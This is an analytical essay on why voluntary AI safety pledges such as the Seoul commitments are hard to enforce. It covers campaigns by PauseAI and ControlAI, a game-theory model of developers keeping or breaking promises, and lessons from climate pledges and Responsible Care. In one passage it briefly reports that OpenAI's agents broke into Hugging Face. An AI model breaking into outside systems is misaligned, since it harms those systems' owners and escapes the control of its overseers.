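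Nothing in the letter hinted at this reasoning. Its signers wrote that Google "would be among the first to abandon" standards it had helped to establish. In fact, six other signatories of the Seoul commitments had missed the framework deadline about six weeks before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of them got far less attention for it.

### ControlAI asks for a ban

ControlAI, another campaign group that works with British politicians, wants to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. In *Superintelligent AI*, it argues that experts rank the risk of extinction with that of nuclear war, a case that does not depend on a developer breaking a commitment.

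ControlAI's work in Parliament is visible in the official record. Lord Hunt, who opened a House of Lords debate on superintelligence on 29 January 2026, thanked the group for its support and urged the government to consider a moratorium and an international agreement. Another peer also thanked ControlAI and noted that it was the second such debate within a month. A bishop wanted an international moratorium, but another speaker thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and asked the government to consider legally requiring companies to open their models to AISI. None of the first six speakers mentioned the Seoul commitments.

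*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter, published by ControlAI, asking Andy Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Three days earlier, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, had introduced the bill under a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

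PauseAI's letter had 36 signatories from Westminster. ControlAI's letter had roughly twice as many, even though it asked for something much more drastic. The timing helped, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and MPs were already alarmed. Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, signed both letters.

ControlAI's signatories also asked Burnham to use the UK's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. In November he proposed his Manchester Compact to the G20, but without the ban they wanted. Campaigners might claim some credit for his choice of the G20, but the UK was about to chair it anyway, and a Commons committee had just called for an international convention on AI safety.

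ControlAI's demand for a law is more ambitious than PauseAI's demands, because a company cannot escape a law by rewriting its own policy, and a law would avoid disputes over what "as appropriate" means. But only governments can pass one, and the British government refused within days. PauseAI asked for things that Google could have done on its own, such as publishing a list of testers with dates, and the group got part of that list.

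### What the publicity obtained

Google's answer about AISI is the disclosure most plausibly due to the letter. Google had not given it after Fortune's question in April or the protest in June, which suggests that the signatures mattered.

Another possible explanation is that Google waited until the facts looked better. In early April AISI may not yet have had the model, in which case a full answer would have been embarrassing. By August Google could cite AISI's involvement in its defence, and it did so in the statement it gave to both TIME and Fortune. Even so, the public learned when AISI got the model only because someone kept asking.

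The parliamentary questions about compliance are harder to credit to the campaign, because MPs could have asked them after reading press coverage of Google's missing report, which had begun in April. The timing is also consistent with the campaign having prompted them, since MPs asked two of the three questions on 2 July, two days after the protest, and PauseAI's volunteers wrote to their MPs sometime before the end of August. Ministers revealed nothing about Google's compliance in their replies.

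Two of the letter's signatories, Baroness Chakrabarti and Viscount Colville, were still pressing ministers about regulation the following February. Both were interested in the subject independently of PauseAI, and probably signed because of that interest.

Publicity has a weak record of getting companies to publish documents. Google released its first model card a week after Fortune's story, but it had already promised a report. Reporters may have hurried it along. xAI published its finished framework 14 weeks after the TechCrunch story, which doesn't look like a response to bad press. The EU's obligations for developers of general-purpose models had taken effect 18 days before xAI published, which may be a better explanation.

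The Midas Project's tracker comes closest to testing whether shaming works, because it graded companies that had published nothing as well as those that had published something. Shaming did poorly on this test, since METR's lists added no companies between March and December 2025. The failing grades may have received too little attention to put much pressure on the companies. Reporters wrote at length about Google and xAI but hardly at all about the Technology Innovation Institute or 01.ai.

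Press coverage worked better in a case unrelated to the summits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that, of the companies it assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it did so only after media reports revealed highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Reporters could expose those clauses because they already existed. When a safety report is missing, reporters have no text to expose, and the company can wait for the story to pass.

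The evidence that press coverage and campaigns changed companies' behaviour is even weaker. Two months after the story about its missed deadline, xAI released Grok 4 without a report. New EU rules could explain Google's faster reporting just as well as the letter could.

The Future of Life Institute has repeatedly graded AI companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios in July 2026 that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He pointed out that more than half of them had answered it, after showing little or no interest at first. Five of the nine answered, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. But the five included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which the institute's reviewers criticised for weakening their promises to pause, so a company can evidently cooperate with its graders while loosening its commitments.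 Tegmark may know of internal arguments that the survey strengthened, though he also has an interest in believing that it did.

Some campaigners have since turned to investors. In 2026 several groups, including The Midas Project, signed a letter about xAI's safety record as its owner, SpaceX, prepared to go public. According to WIRED, they argued that the record could complicate investors' view of the combined company. One of the organisations behind the letter was Guidelight AI Standards, co-founded by Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had criticised how OpenAI interpreted its own rules. Appealing to investors made sense because xAI had largely ignored bad press, but it could work only if investors expected poor safety to cost them money.

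### Whether criticism deters companies from signing

Sixty-three parliamentarians accused Google of a breach of trust over the commitments it signed at Seoul. DeepSeek can't be accused of breaking those commitments because it never signed them. Other companies might conclude that making no commitments is the safest course.

Google, Meta and xAI had all faced criticism over their Seoul promises, but all three still signed another voluntary text at the White House in September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The new text focuses on independent audits and internal controls, and appears to require more outside checking than the Seoul text does. In December, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to ten principles for responsible development, negotiated after a meeting with King Charles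 (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

These companies had strong reasons to sign, regardless of what campaigners might do later. The White House pledge came as the US government chose to stick with self-regulation, which probably matters more to a developer than a week of bad press. A smaller company without an invitation from a head of state has less to gain, and nobody knows how many such companies decided against signing. Larger companies may also have learned from xAI's experience to avoid precise wording.

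The Midas Project has a good answer to the objection. Jimmy Pham, its programme manager, said in February 2025 that companies should not profit from "the reputational benefits of safety promises while failing to follow through on them". If nobody checks, a careless company gets the same credit for signing as a careful one that did more to keep its commitments. Criticism that deters a company from signing does little harm if the company never meant to comply, but it would do harm if the company meant to try.

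PauseAI argues that if companies can ignore their promises while the risks are fairly low, nobody will be able to hold them to account when the risks are existential. In its briefing, PauseAI also said it was pursuing Google to preserve the legitimacy of the summits and to make future regulation easier to pass.

Companies may be suspicious of PauseAI's criticism because broken promises help its case for regulation. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told TIME that voluntary commitments "are just not working" and that it was time for "real regulation". Google could reasonably doubt that any amount of compliance would satisfy a group that wants frontier development to stop. But PauseAI's motives don't affect whether Google explained who had tested its model.

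A related complaint is that campaigns single out the more open companies. Campaigners work from published documents, so a company that publishes more gives them more to criticize. For example, Gallagher's 2026 article for The Midas Project covers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which all have frameworks detailed enough to break or weaken. It does not discuss Mistral, which has no such framework.

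Campaigners can largely avoid this by grading every company and counting silence as a failure. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed overall, and none of them had answered its survey. Anthropic, which publishes a great deal, ranked first in both that index and The Midas Project's tracker. An open letter to a single company doesn't allow that comparison, and PauseAI's mentioned no other developer.

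### Who still cites the Seoul commitments

Campaigners still cited the Seoul text in 2026, mostly as background. Gallagher wrote that the major American developers had promised world leaders in Seoul to follow their safety frameworks, and she measured xAI's lateness against the Seoul deadline. She wanted someone other than the companies to write the rules, arguing that rules companies write for themselves will tend towards the weakest. She did not ask the companies to return to their Seoul promises.

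By September The Midas Project had a stronger text to cite, California's AI safety law. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework it published in May, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6, first as a preview, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

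Tyler Johnston, who founded the group, called the Seoul commitments "an extraordinary step forward" in February 2025. He later told Fortune that under California's rule, companies choose their own rules and then have to follow through, a description that would have fitted the Seoul commitments just as well. His group again compared what a company had promised to publish with what it had published, but this time OpenAI could face a fine if California's authorities agree with him.

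## Why voluntary pledges are hard to enforce

The Seoul commitments are hard to enforce because most of the wording lets a company dispute that it broke a promise, and because nobody has both the right to demand an answer and a strong reason to do so. The second problem is serious because, in a simple game between two developers, a developer that expects no response to a breach gains by breaking its promise, even if it cares a great deal about the future. There are still good arguments for voluntary pledges, but research on environmental treaties gives some reason to think that governments could have added outside monitoring at Seoul without losing many signatories.

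### How the Seoul text scores

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures how law-like an agreement is on three scales. Obligation is how strongly the rules legally bind the parties. Precision is how clearly the rules define what the parties must do. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given to others, such as courts, to interpret and apply the rules. An agreement can be strong on one scale and weak on another. For example, the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The scales describe agreements between states, but they fit company pledges well enough.

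The Seoul text ranks at or near the bottom on obligation because it describes all the companies' promises as "voluntary commitments", even though it uses strong verbs such as "undertake" and "commit".

Delegation, the authority given to third parties to interpret rules and settle disputes, is just as low. The scale for settling disputes runs from courts down to pure political bargaining, and the Seoul text has no procedure even for bargaining. The signatories gave AISI no authority to decide whether a developer had met its commitments.

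Precision varies from one promise to the next.

| Promise | Room for interpretation |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by the French summit | Little, though xAI's draft shows that companies can stretch the word "framework" |
| Assess each frontier model before deployment (I) | Some, over "frontier" and "deployment" |
| Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" (I) | A great deal |
| Stop if risks cannot stay below the thresholds (IV) | Depends on the company's own framework; if that is vague, nobody can tell whether it complied |
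| Be transparent with the public (VII) | A great deal, with two exceptions and no date |
| Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" (VIII) | Some, over whether the promise applies to every model |

Vague wording causes fewer problems when a court can interpret it. American antitrust law prohibits "conspiracies in restraint of trade", and judges have built up detailed precedents about what that means. Abbott and colleagues point out that where courts and agencies are weak, the parties usually interpret vague rules for themselves. The Seoul text is vague and no court interprets it, so each company decides what "as appropriate" means.

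But precise rules are not always stricter than vague ones. If drivers normally do 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 40, a speed limit of 55 wouldn't slow them down at all. xAI's limit for lying under pressure was similarly loose, since it would have permitted a model that lied 49% of the time.

Most of the Seoul text belongs in the lowest of the eight categories that Abbott and colleagues describe, alongside the Group of Seven. The framework deadline is one category higher, alongside the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a fairly precise accord on European security that its parties explicitly made non-binding. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their scales so that researchers could study whether parties comply more with more law-like agreements, so a low score doesn't mean that companies will break their promises.

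### Why anyone keeps an unenforceable promise

Governments often keep promises that no court could enforce. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) attributes this to the risk that breaking a promise will damage a government's reputation, provoke retaliation or end the other side's cooperation.

Reputation matters because a party that breaks its word gets less in return for its next promise. This penalty seems to have been small for AI developers. The White House accepted new promises from Google, Meta and xAI despite criticism over the Seoul summit commitments.

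Retaliation also hurts whoever carries it out, for example when they cancel a contract that both sides wanted. So in an agreement with many members, each would rather leave it to another.

The third consequence of breaking a promise, which Guzman and Meyer call reciprocity, is that the other side stops keeping its own. That prospect gives each side a reason to comply without any separate punishment. The United States and Canada have shared their boundary waters on this basis since 1909. Reciprocity works badly in large groups, since nobody abandons a big environmental agreement because one small country broke it. But a few frontier developers compete closely and watch each other's releases, so it might work among them.

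### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers release comparable models in a series of rounds. In each round, a developer either publishes its safety report on time or rushes the model out without one. The numbers below stand for everything the developers value, such as sales and reputation.

| | Rival publishes on time | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer publishes on time** | Each earns 3 | Developer earns 0, rival earns 4 |
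| **Developer rushes** | Developer earns 4, rival earns 0 | Each earns 1 |

If the two developers play only once, each does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. A developer that rushes earns 4 instead of 3 if its rival publishes on time, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival also rushes. So both rush and earn 1, although each would earn 3 if both published on time. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

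Repeating the game can change the result. Suppose both developers publish on time until one responds to a breach, after which both rush forever. The threat is credible because a developer that expects its rival to rush does better by rushing too.

Let *w* be the weight that a developer gives to the next round compared with the current one. If *w* is 2/3, earning 3 in the next round is worth 2 today. Let *p* be the probability that the rival notices a breach and responds to it. A developer that is thinking of rushing can then compare the gain with the expected loss:

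1. By rushing now it earns 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1.
2. If the rival responds, the developer earns 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time.
3. Later losses count for less, so together they are worth 2*w* + 2*w*² + 2*w*³ + …, which adds up to 2*w*/(1 − *w*).
4. The rival responds only with probability *p*, so the expected loss is 2*pw*/(1 − *w*).
5. Keeping the promise pays if this loss is at least as large as the gain: 2*pw*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 1.
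6. Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 2*pw* ≥ 1 − *w*. Adding *w* to both sides gives *w*(1 + 2*p*) ≥ 1.

The promise therefore holds if

*w* ≥ 1/(1 + 2*p*).

The threshold is the same for a developer that plans to keep rushing until the rival responds, because it faces the same choice again after each breach that draws no response.

| Chance that the rival notices and responds (*p*) | Lowest weight on the next round at which keeping the promise pays |
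|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 1/10 | 5/6 |
| 0 | 1 |

In the last row, where nobody ever responds to a broken promise, keeping the promise is worthwhile only if the developer values the next round as much as the current one. A developer that prefers money now to money later, or thinks the rivalry might end, values the next round less, so it does better by breaking the promise.

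The weight a developer gives to the next release depends on its patience and on whether it expects the race to continue. Models come out every few months, so ordinary impatience hardly lowers the weight. But a developer may expect one company to pull decisively ahead soon and end the race. If it values the next release at 90% of this one and sees a 70% chance of a comparable next round, its weight is 0.63, which is slightly too low to sustain the promise when *p* is 1/4.

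*p* is the chance that someone notices a breach multiplied by the chance that someone then responds. If outsiders notice nine breaches in ten but only one in ten of those gets a response, *p* is 0.09 and the threshold is about 0.85. In the Seoul cases, the problem seems to have been a lack of response more than a failure to notice. Reporters were asking about Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing report within about a week, and The Midas Project caught xAI's missed deadline within three days. But there is no sign that any rival stopped publishing its own reports in response.

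Better testing would solve only part of the problem. In September 2026, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the tools she had in mind included ways to report failed safety checks to people outside the company and a duty to fix the faults. These measures would make it more likely that someone acts on the problems testers find.

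### What the game leaves out

The payoffs are invented, and the results depend on them. If rushing alone earned 5 instead of 4, the threshold at a *p* of 1/4 would rise from 2/3 to 4/5. If customers avoided models without safety reports, rushing might earn nothing extra, and developers would then have no reason to break the promise. Many developers publish on time even though rivals don't punish lapses, so something like this must be true of some of them. New legal duties and a company's own policies could also explain this.

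The game also assumes that everyone can tell a breach from an honest delay. But a report may be late because the tests found something that needed more work, and it would be a mistake to end cooperation forever over one false alarm. The two developers would probably forgive a breach anyway, since both earn more by resuming cooperation, but a developer that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep its promise.

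A more serious omission is that the table includes no payoff for the public. Developers punish a rushed release with more rushed releases, which also harms people who use the models or live with the consequences. OpenAI's clause on marginal risk has the same drawback, because relaxing safeguards in response to a careless rival may be fair to OpenAI but adds no protection for anyone else.

A fine could deter a developer from rushing even if it cared nothing about the future, and whatever its rival did. Suppose rushing would gain the developer 1, and a regulator would fine it an amount *F* with probability *p*. The fine would average *pF*, so setting *F* to at least 1/*p* would remove the temptation. If *p* were 1/4, the fine would need to be at least 4.

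Real companies can also choose whether to promise anything. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) includes this choice in a model of an AI race. Simulated developers compete in pairs for a large prize. Working safely is slower and costs more, and working unsafely risks a disaster. Before each race, a pair can agree to work safely. A developer that agrees and then cheats can lose speed as a punishment, but one that openly declines goes unpunished. Over time, developers copy whichever strategies do best.

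In the simulations, voluntary promises backed by punishment reduced unsafe work where it was a problem and left risk-taking alone where it was worthwhile in the model. But the punishment had to be effective. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, developers that promised safety and never delivered it could survive in the population. Han and colleagues also describe "second-order free-riders", developers that keep their own promises but leave the punishing to others.

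The Seoul commitments resemble this model, but without the punishment for broken promises. The model also understates the harm of disasters, because it assumes that the reckless developer loses its winnings and nobody else is hurt. For example, if unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, unsafe work counts as better for the group whenever the chance of disaster is below one in three. That conclusion doesn't hold for the severe risks covered by the Seoul text, so the simulations are much stronger evidence for punishing broken promises than for leaving companies free to make no promises.

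### Why so few breaches get a response

Vague wording makes it risky to accuse a company of breaking a pledge. A minister can safely criticize a company for missing a clear deadline, but if the pledge only calls for action "as appropriate", the accusation may lead to a dispute over what that phrase requires. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on the White House pledges. The pledges gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so the researchers had to break eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions of their own.

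The same study shows how much companies can keep private. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Those 11 may still have protected their weights, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, and companies have good reason not to publish security details that could help thieves. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company that publishes nothing has good security or none.

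Paragraph I of the Seoul text has the same problem, since only the developer knows for certain when it finished its tests. Guzman and Meyer observe that without a neutral party to establish the facts, whoever complains cannot credibly show that the other side was at fault.

It is also unclear who should complain when a company breaks a pledge. Under international law, only a state injured by a breach has standing, the right to bring a claim. A late safety report injures nobody in particular, and the Seoul text doesn't specify who the promises are made to. Anyone can still complain, and governments regularly use political pressure over non-binding agreements, but the company has no obligation to reply. When people asked whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google went months without answering.

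Each summit also had a different host. The framework deadline fell at the start of the French summit, and the French government was not one of the two that had announced the promise. The UK had also changed governments by then. Other work passed from host to host in the same way, including the plan for shared risk thresholds in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The official statement from the French summit focused on other subjects.

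A government that hosts a summit also has an interest in the summit's success. On the day of the Seoul announcement, Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given reports that developers had been slow to give AISI access. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and called them a historic first. A government that has publicly praised the agreements will not be eager to announce that a signatory broke them.

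Having several host governments can make silence more likely, even if all of them want someone to complain. Suppose four governments would each gain 2 from an official complaint, whoever made it, and the one that complained would lose 1 in goodwill from the company. A government on its own would complain, because 2 is more than 1. With four, each would prefer that another did it. If they decide independently and reason alike, each would stay silent about 79% of the time, because complaining and waiting are equally good when there is a 1/2 chance that the other three all stay silent. Nobody would then complain in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% if there were only two governments.

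The hosts differ, and the UK probably had the most to lose by complaining, because AISI needs developers' permission to test their models. If its loss from complaining were greater than 2, the UK would never complain, whatever the other hosts did. This is only a possible explanation for the hosts' silence, since nothing on the public record shows that they reasoned this way.

### The case for voluntary pledges

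The companies agreed to the Seoul text less than seven months after the Bletchley summit, while the UK still had no law on frontier AI safety in November 2026, two and a half years after Seoul. The alternative to a company pledge is usually a statute, which a legislature must pass. Between states, where the alternative is a treaty, Guzman and Meyer think scholars exaggerate how much faster non-binding agreements are, since many governments can also conclude treaties without much trouble from their legislatures.

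Pledges can also cover companies that a national law would not. The UK government emphasised that Zhipu, from China, and the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates, were among the first signatories, and no British law could control how either develops its models at home. Yet by December 2025, neither company had produced a safety framework under the pledge, nor had any other Chinese signatory.

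Guzman and Meyer argue that governments can often get more demanding terms in exchange for leaving an agreement non-binding. Paragraph IV may be an example, because it is hard to imagine 16 companies accepting a legal duty not to develop a model at all if they could not make it safe enough. But non-binding terms are hard to enforce, and when Anthropic withdrew its own version of the promise, it faced only criticism.

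A stronger argument for voluntary pledges is that they leave room to learn. In May 2024 nobody knew how best to test for dangerous capabilities, and a detailed law might have locked in bad methods. Guzman and Meyer distinguish between departing from a rule to profit while others keep complying and departing from it to move everyone to a better rule. A nonbinding agreement makes both kinds of departure easier, so it is worth having only if the improvements outweigh the cheating.

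Anthropic's February 2026 revision proposed standards for the whole industry but also freed the company from a burdensome duty. No outside body reviews such changes, so readers have to decide for themselves which motive mattered more.

Guzman and Meyer also defend light penalties. When one state punishes another, both usually lose, so accepting a few more breaches can be sensible if it limits the damage. This argument is much weaker for companies, because a fine moves money from the company to the public instead of destroying it, and courts that can impose fines already exist. Guzman and Meyer also observe that large firms rarely leave important final agreements with each other unenforceable.

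Non-binding promises can also lead to binding law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, but binding covenants followed. Governments agreed a vague convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and added the precise Montreal Protocol two years later. According to Tech Monitor, Bengio hoped for something similar from the Seoul summit, which he called a step towards "an international governance regime". Stelling and colleagues note that laws have since begun to rely on safety frameworks.

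International rules don't always become more law-like over time. Abbott and colleagues point out that those on whaling did not, and that those on exchange rates became less law-like. A pledge can also delay a law if it gives what Wang and colleagues call "the illusion" that a company is taking significant action.

Even when companies comply with a pledge, it may not have changed what they do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that states often comply with treaties because they agreed only to things they were mostly doing already. The same may be true of the frameworks, because companies had begun publishing them before the Seoul summit, as METR notes. The pledge deserves credit only for frameworks that companies would otherwise have published later or not at all.

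### Would penalties have kept companies from signing?

Defenders of voluntary pledges often argue that companies would have refused anything stricter. Nobody can check this directly, but environmental treaties offer a rough test because there are hundreds of them and they vary in strictness.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined more than 200 treaties open to every country. Specific obligations reduced the number of countries that ratified a treaty. Monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect, although the researchers had expected them to deter countries too. Treaties that offered assistance or a way to settle disputes attracted more countries.

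Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, used closely related data on about 160 countries and 220 treaties between 1950 and 2000 but reached a less encouraging result, that "hard" treaties deterred ratification. Their measure of hardness combined numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement, and dispute settlement. If the targets caused most of the deterrent effect, as the earlier study suggests, the two results are compatible.

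Both studies are biased in favour of strict treaties because they cover only agreements that governments concluded, leaving out treaties whose proposed penalties caused negotiations to fail. Companies also differ from countries in that they have shareholders and can sometimes move their operations abroad.

Even so, the findings suggest that the Seoul hosts could have asked for a body to monitor compliance and settle disputes about the wording, and might have lost few signatories by doing so. The body could even have appealed to a company like Google, which called the accusations against it "inaccurate" but had no neutral party to confirm this.

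Penalties are harder because they need precise rules. Nobody could fairly fine a company for misjudging what was "appropriate". The hosts would have had to replace that word with dates and numbers, and specific obligations deterred countries in the treaty data.

In the two-developer game, a company benefits from accepting a penalty if it also binds the rival, because both then publish on time and earn 3 instead of 1. But a company that signs alone earns 0 if its rival rushes, so it might reasonably refuse. This may explain why developers can support compulsory rules while resisting stricter promises of their own. For example, OpenAI backed a bill in Congress in September 2026 that would require frontier developers to admit outside evaluators, according to Rubio-Licht. However, its support came after a summer of serious incidents, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have accepted in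 May 2024.

Strict penalties would probably have kept some companies from signing the commitments at the Seoul summit. The companies most likely to refuse were those with no safety framework and no firm plan to write one. Without them, the governments would have announced a shorter and less international list of signatories, but the public would have lost few safety frameworks.

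## Climate and deforestation pledges: what studies found

Researchers have studied many of the voluntary pledges that companies made about pollution and forests long before the Seoul summit, and they usually could not detect any consequences for companies that broke them. The main exception is the Amazon Soy Moratorium, under which grain traders refused to buy soy grown on newly cleared land. It cut deforestation by about a third in the areas at risk, because satellites showed where forest had been cleared and the traders bought nearly all of the region's soy. Frontier AI also has a small number of powerful companies, but no major buyer is known to have turned a developer away for breaking a summit promise.

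### Emissions targets that disappeared

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions ended in 2020. They took the targets from CDP, which collects climate data from companies, and kept only those that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's emissions, either from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

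Of the 1,041 companies, 633 (61%) reported meeting their targets and 88 (8.5%) reported failing. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets without disclosing the result. Counting only the companies that disclosed a result would give a success rate of 88%.

Many of the targets that disappeared were probably failures. Some companies had promised to cut their total emissions, rather than emissions per unit of output, and still published the totals. From those totals, Jiang and colleagues calculated that 63% of these companies would have missed their targets. If that share held for all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 290 of the 1,041 companies missed their targets, more than three times as many as reported failing. Some companies, though, replaced the target with a more ambitious one for a later year. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15%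 happened in 2020.

Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that when 2020 arrived, Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its target for that year in its financial statements. It had instead promised to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

Jiang and colleagues found press coverage of 48 successes, but only three failures and no disappearances. The three failures covered were those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, which had all already admitted them in their own sustainability reports. The researchers found reports from 78 of the companies that failed, and only 26 of these acknowledged missing the target.

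The researchers then checked whether companies that missed their targets faced penalties. They looked at share prices in the three days around the news, and compared these companies with those that had met their targets on later shareholder proposals, the tone of environmental coverage and environmental ratings. They found no significant penalty overall, although one rating agency marked down companies that had missed easy targets. Announcing a target, by contrast, had improved both a company's ratings and the tone of its coverage.

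The study included only 88 companies that missed their targets, so it could have failed to detect a small penalty. Publicity may also hurt companies. Over about two weeks around the coverage, Kraft Heinz shares fell 5.8% more than expected from the market's movements, and FedEx shares fell 4.2% more. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. But these are only two cases, and other news may have moved the shares. Companies in the study also reported their own results to CDP, and those with 2020 targets were larger and had better environmental records than others that reported there, so results for companies in general could be worse.

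Frontier AI developers get much more attention than most companies that made climate or deforestation pledges. But the six signatories with no safety framework got little attention, much like the companies whose emissions targets disappeared. The Seoul text is stronger on paper than a typical emissions target, because companies have to publicly explain a change of approach.

### Why polluters joined Responsible Care

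The effect of a voluntary programme is hard to measure because companies choose whether to join, which creates what researchers call a selection effect. A useless programme looks effective if the cleanest companies sign up, and a useful one can look like a failure if the dirtiest join to improve their image.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tried to deal with the problem by studying Responsible Care, a programme that the main US chemical trade association started in October 1989. The industry's reputation was very poor at the time. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. This gave the companies a shared interest in behaving better. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry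 often suffers when companies fail to regulate themselves. Each company may then leave the work to the others.

Responsible Care had much in common with the Seoul commitments. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of the study.

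Federal rules required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, so King and Lenox did not have to rely on what the association published. They studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 in four steps:

1. They added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones.
2. For each type of plant in each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit.
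3. They scored each plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.
4. They combined the plants' scores into a score for each company and tracked how it changed from year to year.

Companies that polluted more than similar ones were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known companies. King and Lenox suggest that membership protected companies after an accident, because they could point to the programme as evidence that they had followed accepted practice. Polluters had the most to gain from this, and nobody outside checked whether they had followed the codes.

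Members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler models they improved more slowly. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter model that allowed for lasting differences between companies, such as more careful reporting. But that model's estimate of the programme's effect relies only on companies that joined or left during the study, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 companies. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care helped, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

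The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the period, but the improvement sped up after 1990 mainly among companies that had not joined Responsible Care. One explanation is that critics turned their attention to the non-members. The association could still have presented the industry-wide fall as a success for its programme. The study covers only toxic emissions, and Responsible Care may have done more for worker safety or accident prevention.

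The American nuclear industry had more success with its own programme. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credited the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so the threat of a shutdown may not explain all of the difference.

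King and Lenox concluded that a programme probably needs "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later added that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. In frontier AI, the informed outsiders are mostly not the ones who can apply pressure. For example, AISI can examine a model closely when the developer agrees but cannot penalise the company, while reporters can embarrass a company but cannot see its internal tests.

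Selection effects would also bias a simple comparison between the Seoul signatories and other developers, because some signatories had safety frameworks before the summit. Only four companies joined later, which is too few for a before-and-after test like the one in King and Lenox's stricter model.

### Pledges that were easy to leave

Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance promised to cut the emissions linked to their loans and investments to net zero by 2050. The alliance started in 2021 with UN backing and had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Banks began to leave in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that some US lawmakers had accused members of breaching antitrust rules, which restrict agreements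 between competitors.

The alliance tried to keep its members by asking less of them. Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reports that it gave banks more flexibility in April 2025. In August its leaders asked the banks to vote on replacing it with guidance any bank could use, and the alliance closed on 3 October. A similar group for asset managers had suspended its work earlier that year, soon after BlackRock left (ESG Dive, 2025).

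A bank that left the alliance avoided publicly missing a target, so nobody could accuse it of breaking its promise. The Seoul commitments are just as easy to leave. It is less clear how much the alliance's closure harmed the climate. ECGI's *When corporate climate promises don't match the numbers*, a review of a lecture by the economist Marcin Kacperczyk, reports that companies treated banks' demands to cut emissions as a cost of doing business.

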